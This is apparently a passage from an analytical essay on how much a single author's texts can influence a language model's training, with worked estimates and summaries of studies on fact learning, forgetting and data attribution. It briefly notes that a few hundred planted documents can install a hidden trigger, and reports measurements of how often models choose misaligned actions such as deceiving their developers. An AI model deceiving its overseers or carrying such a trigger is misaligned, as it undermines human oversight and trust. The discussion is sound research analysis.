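2. The influence of existing documents predicts what a new document would do.
3. One author's texts are few, and they are ordinary examples of their kind.
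4. The effects of her texts add up.
5. Therefore, her leverage is small.

The evidence for many sources is good for long, ordinary answers but weaker for short facts.

Influence scores are less reliable for new documents than for existing ones. A score estimates the effect of adding another copy of a text the model was already trained on, but a new text may contain something the model cannot yet predict. Other people may also quote it, answer it or adopt its ideas, which would change the rest of the corpus.

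Whether an author's texts are few and ordinary depends on the subject. A hundred pages are a tiny share of what has been written about religion, but they may be most of what exists on a small parish church.

Adding up the separate effects of an author's texts may not give their combined effect. The sum can be too high or too low, depending on how the texts overlap, and it can be far too low for facts that the model has already learned well.

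Even a small influence on a model can change many answers. If an author raises the probability of an answer from 50 to 52.5 percent and a million people ask the question, about 25,000 of them will get a different answer. Cowen's case for persuading models "even a smidgen" depends on this multiplication, so diffuse influence is not an objection to it.

### Three cases with assumed numbers

All the numbers in these cases are assumptions, chosen to show what the argument depends on.

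In the first case, an author has written a book's worth of essays on a widely discussed question. They fill 200 sequences of 512 tokens, about 100,000 tokens in all. Each sequence adds 0.0005 nats to the log-odds of her preferred answer, which is the difference between its log-probability and that of the only alternative. If the effects add up, the total is 0.1 nats, and a model that was evenly divided now chooses her answer with probability

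$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1}} \approx 0.525.$$

This assumes the whole effect falls on the choice. If most of the 0.1 nats affects the wording of a long answer, the choice barely changes.

The assumed influence of 0.0005 nats per sequence is generous. Grosse and colleagues found no influence above 1 nat among 5 million sequences. If the highest score is 1 nat and the scores follow the power law they fitted to the refusal query, with an exponent of 2.28, then a sequence with an influence of 0.0005 nats is in the top 0.34 percent. The assumption requires all 200 of the author's sequences to rank that high.

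In the second case, the author dominates a rare subject, having written 20 of the 22 documents that state some fact. Under the invented curve from the previous section, $f(n)=-6.1+6n/(n+2)$, the probability of the correct answer is 4.5 percent with only the other two documents and 55 percent with all 22, so her leverage is 2.5 nats. An attribution study of the finished model would miss most of it, because deleting any one document lowers the log-probability by only about 0.02 nats. The individual effects of her 20 documents add up to 0.43 nats, about a sixth of her leverage.

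In the third case, she writes 20 documents that repeat a fact already stated in 1,000 others. On the same curve, they add about 0.0002 nats, and the model gives the right answer with 89 percent probability whether or not she publishes them.

| Case | Her texts | Texts by others | Leverage (nats) | Probability without her texts | Probability with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common theme | 200 | Very many | 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% |
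| Rare subject | 20 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5% | 55% |
| Repeated message | 20 | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 89% | 89% |

The same 20 documents have about 10,000 times as much influence on the rare subject as on the familiar fact. The argument from diffuse influence holds for the common theme and the repeated message, but not for the rare subject.

Authors acting together can have much more leverage than the sum of what each has alone. If fifty authors had each written 20 of the 1,000 documents, any one of them could withhold her work without effect, but if all fifty did, the model would almost never give the right answer.

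### How much a model learns from each exposure

The rare-subject case depends on an invented curve that rises steeply from the first document. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the start of the real curve. They wrote 120 passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Some passages appeared once, some ten times word for word, and some in ten different wordings, with 100 training steps between exposures. After every step, they measured the log-probability of short phrases that depended on the invented facts.

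The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then declined as the model trained on other text. The average gain was largest for passages inserted only once, because the first exposure has the biggest effect. This supports the claim that the curve starts steeply, and it is a reason not to predict a new text's effect from the scores of familiar ones.

The gain per exposure was also larger for the 7-billion-parameter model than for the smaller one. This is compatible with the lower influences Grosse and colleagues reported for their largest model. That model probably already assigned those completions high probability, whereas the invented facts were new to every model. Low influence scores for existing text in a large model therefore don't mean that the model would learn little from new text.

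Forgetting limits a single author's influence. In the OLMo models, the share of the gain retained from an exposure to a fact fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training steps since that exposure doubled. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which the model loses each gain before the next one arrives and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They estimated the threshold by extending a fitted line to zero, and they caution that the real one probably varies between facts. If they are right, the first few pages on a subject have no lasting effect, and an author who has written the only two may have no influence at all.

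Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, measured how much text is enough to teach a model the contents of a passage. They had another model paraphrase four of the invented passages 10,000 times each. While they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, an algorithm tested its knowledge every 1,000 steps and inserted more paraphrases if it was behind schedule or fewer if it was ahead. By the end, the model answered 25 percent of the questions about the passages correctly. The algorithm had inserted 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per passage, so each passage made up about 0.003 percent of the training data.

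At 500 tokens each, 6.5 million tokens is about 13,000 retellings, more than sixty times the output of the author in the common-theme case. This is probably far more than the minimum, because the schedule required the model to learn a little early on, so much of the text only replaced what it had forgotten. Bordt and Pawelczyk also note that machine-written paraphrases may be less informative than natural text. Still, the experiment suggests that being the only source on a subject is not enough.

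How the requirement grows with the corpus is unclear. If a model must see a fact in a fixed share of its data, such as 0.003 percent, a hypothetical 10-trillion-token corpus would require 300 million tokens, which no individual could write. If it needs a fixed number of exposures instead, 6.5 million tokens would still be enough. Chang and colleagues' results on forgetting favor a fixed share, though larger models gain more from each exposure. A few hundred planted documents can install a narrow trigger, but that case is different because a trigger is a rare string that almost nothing else in the corpus competes with.

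A few exposures also had little effect on benchmark scores in the same training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted the correct answers to benchmark questions in the training data. Four repetitions raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19 points.

Gains per exposure can be much larger when a model is trained on little else. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to link search queries to web pages. The average gain per trained pair was 1.50 nats after two exposures and 5.39 after 16, or 0.75 and 0.34 nats per exposure. These figures are hundreds of times the 0.0005 nats assumed above. But the model was trained only on such pairs, so it did not have to retain them through long stretches of unrelated text.

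Engineering choices also affect rare subjects the most. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) compared standard training with training in four-bit arithmetic, which requires less computation. On synthetic data, four-bit training raised the loss by 0.67 to 0.85 nats for facts seen one to four times, but by at most 0.07 nats for facts seen 32 times or more. A developer might not notice, because the text used to check a model's progress rarely contains rare facts. An author who has written the only few pages on a subject can therefore lose some of her influence on the model through a decision that has little effect on widely covered subjects.

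### Influential texts, copies and retellings

Influence has a heavy tail, and some author wrote the most influential sequence for any given completion. If five million sequences are divided among authors with 200 each, that author is one of 25,000. If the sequence has an influence of 1 nat, all of it on a choice between two equally likely options, it raises the probability of one option from 50 to 73 percent.

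An author chosen at random has a 1 in 25,000 chance of having this much influence on a completion, and a different author would have it on another completion. Under a power law with an exponent of 2.28, the median sequence has about 38 percent of the mean influence. But influence is not distributed among authors at random. The essays on machine goals that ranked high for Anthropic's assistant were about the subject it was discussing, and few people were writing about that subject when the essays appeared. A writer can improve her odds by choosing a subject that models will later discuss, before many others write about it.

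If 50 websites reprint an essay and the developer keeps every copy, the model trains on it 50 times, but developers usually remove duplicates. Even when the copies stay, their lasting effect is smaller than their initial effect suggests. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, identical passages produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but the model tended to forget them faster. After 2,000 steps, repetition and paraphrasing had raised the log-probability by similar amounts.

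Varied wording worked much better than repetition in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026). The study fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one after another. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 36.8 percent of questions about the first nineteen when trained on varied examples, and 2.9 percent when trained on repeated statements. Similarly, in *Octen-WebGR*, training on different queries for the same page helped with new queries, but repeating the same queries did not.

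Retellings by other people therefore probably do more for an idea than reprints of the original. Whether they count toward the author's leverage depends on what would have happened without her. Suppose that for each of her 200 sequences, other people write ten more that would not exist without hers. At 0.0005 nats each, the 2,200 sequences add up to 1.1 nats, enough to raise the probability of a choice from 50 to 75 percent. An influence score for her essays would not include the retellings. If others would have had the same idea a month later, her leverage is close to zero, although her essays' influence scores would be the same.

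The spread of influence also limits what an author can achieve by withholding her work. If she removes her essays from the web, the articles that discuss them remain. A model can even reproduce exact wording without training on an exact copy. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed 74.4 percent of a set of test passages word for word, although none appeared verbatim in its training data.

Language models also generalize by theme, so a scene about a spaceship's computer can affect how an assistant talks about being shut down. This extends a text's influence to more kinds of answers, but it does the same for every other text on the theme, so the author has a smaller share of the influence on each answer.

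### Adding millions of documents about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether texts can change a broad trait. It examines whether models behave worse because so much of their training data describes AI as dangerous. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

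The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often they chose the misaligned one, such as deceiving their developers. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles, but none covered those drawn from textbooks:

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
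| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had a large effect, even on scenarios that none of them described, while the misaligned ones had little or none. One explanation is that the ordinary data already contained so much text about dangerous AI that adding more made little difference, but Tice and colleagues did not test this. Their error bars reflect only differences between prompts, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent could also be chance variation between training runs.

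Most of the difference survived further training. Both models were fine-tuned on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, and tested with a prompt telling them to be helpful and harmless. The model trained on aligned examples made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. This counts against Alexander's claim that developers' training will override the corpus, at least for this trait. But the safety examples in the fine-tuning data mostly concerned misuse by users, not deception or power-seeking by the AI, and a company that targeted the trait directly might well erase the difference.

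These results reflect the combined effect of many documents. The aligned model was trained on about 7.5 million synthetic documents, or roughly 5.5 billion tokens, which is as much text as 54,000 authors would produce if each wrote 200 sequences. Each article scenario had about 2,800 documents.

A rough calculation gives one author's share. A fall from 45 to 9 percent is a change of about 2.1 nats in the log-odds, though this treats an average over many scenarios as a single choice. If all 7.5 million documents contributed equally, 200 of them would account for 0.00006 nats. If only the 2,800 documents about a given scenario affected behavior in it, 200 of those would account for 0.15 nats, slightly more than in the common-theme case. The textbook results favor the lower figure, because behavior in those scenarios changed just as much without any documents about them.

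Neither figure measures the effect of adding the first 200 documents alone. If the effect saturates, those documents would have a much larger effect than an average 200. An experiment that added 200, 2,000 and 20,000 documents would directly measure how much a single author can change the model's behavior.

A document's influence also depends on when the model trains on it. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the aligned documents only in the last 10 percent of training. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found signs that late data have a disproportionate effect on the finished model. A text may therefore have much more influence in this final stage than in the general crawl, but the developer, not the author, chooses which texts to include in that stage.

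### Rewriting influential examples

If influence scores predict the effect of changing the data, changing the highest-ranked examples should change the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in fine-tuning in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used four models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied one behavior, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, took 2.5 percent of the data from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained each model with the data in the same order.

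Deleting these influential examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, and some models moved opposite to the direction the scores predicted. The models changed much more when the researchers kept the questions but rewrote the answers. They declined more often when the new answers declined and less often when the new answers complied. Rewriting influential examples changed the models more than rewriting random ones.

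This result makes it harder to infer a new text's effect from existing scores, even when those scores seem to support the skeptic. An influence function describes something close to doubling an example's weight, yet the effect of doubling was still unpredictable. The rewritten examples mattered because they taught the model something different, which the original scores do not measure. An author who writes something new is in a similar position, except that her text competes with the old ones instead of replacing them.

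The experiment also shows that whoever controls the fine-tuning data has the most influence over such behavior. They can change how the model responds to a whole class of questions by rewriting one example in forty, while someone who publishes on the web has no comparable power.

Even when Luo and colleagues rewrote top-ranked examples, the models' behavior often changed quickly and then drifted back as fine-tuning continued. They report similar limits for Infusion, an earlier method that makes small edits to influential examples. It changed behavior reliably only in image models, and its effects on language models faded with longer training.

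### The author as a subject

Almost every writer is the main source of text about one rare subject, herself. Few other people describe her opinions in detail, and her name or pseudonym connects texts that would otherwise be scattered. So Cowen's hope that models will reproduce how he thinks is much more plausible than his hope of persuading them on questions everyone discusses. The "Gwern" character fits this pattern too, since it carries the name of one writer, who says he was one of the only people asking what it was like to be a language model. But this account of its origin is Janus's interpretation, and confirming it would require training a model without Gwern's texts.

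A model's imitation of a writer's style seems to depend on many of her passages together. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on literary books and another on Wikipedia abstracts. They had the models write text, found the training passages that most influenced it, and trained for one more step on those passages. For the literary text, the top passage changed the probability of the output by 98 percent, and the top 20 together changed it by 471 percent. For the encyclopedic text, the top passage alone changed it by 134 percent, more than the 77 percent for the top 20. The measure counts decreases as well as increases. The literary corpus also had only 2 million tokens, so each author's share was far larger than it would be in a real corpus.

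A model may also cite a writer without having learned anything from her work. Alexander reports that GPT sometimes refers him to his own blog posts. An assistant that searches the web can find a post when someone asks a question, even if the post had no effect on the model's parameters. Being found through search may matter more than influencing training to a writer who, like Goedecke, mainly wants to reach human readers.

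Gwern's most ambitious claim is that early texts set a direction that later models will amplify. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* identifies the central question as whether influence grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next. Suppose each generation multiplies the shift it inherits by a factor $r$. After five generations, the 0.1 nats of the common-theme case become 0.25 if $r$ is 1.2 and 0.03 if $r$ is 0.8. Neither Gwern nor Cowen estimates $r$. It would depend on how much of the next model's training data the current model generates, and on whether developers filter out the current model's opinions.
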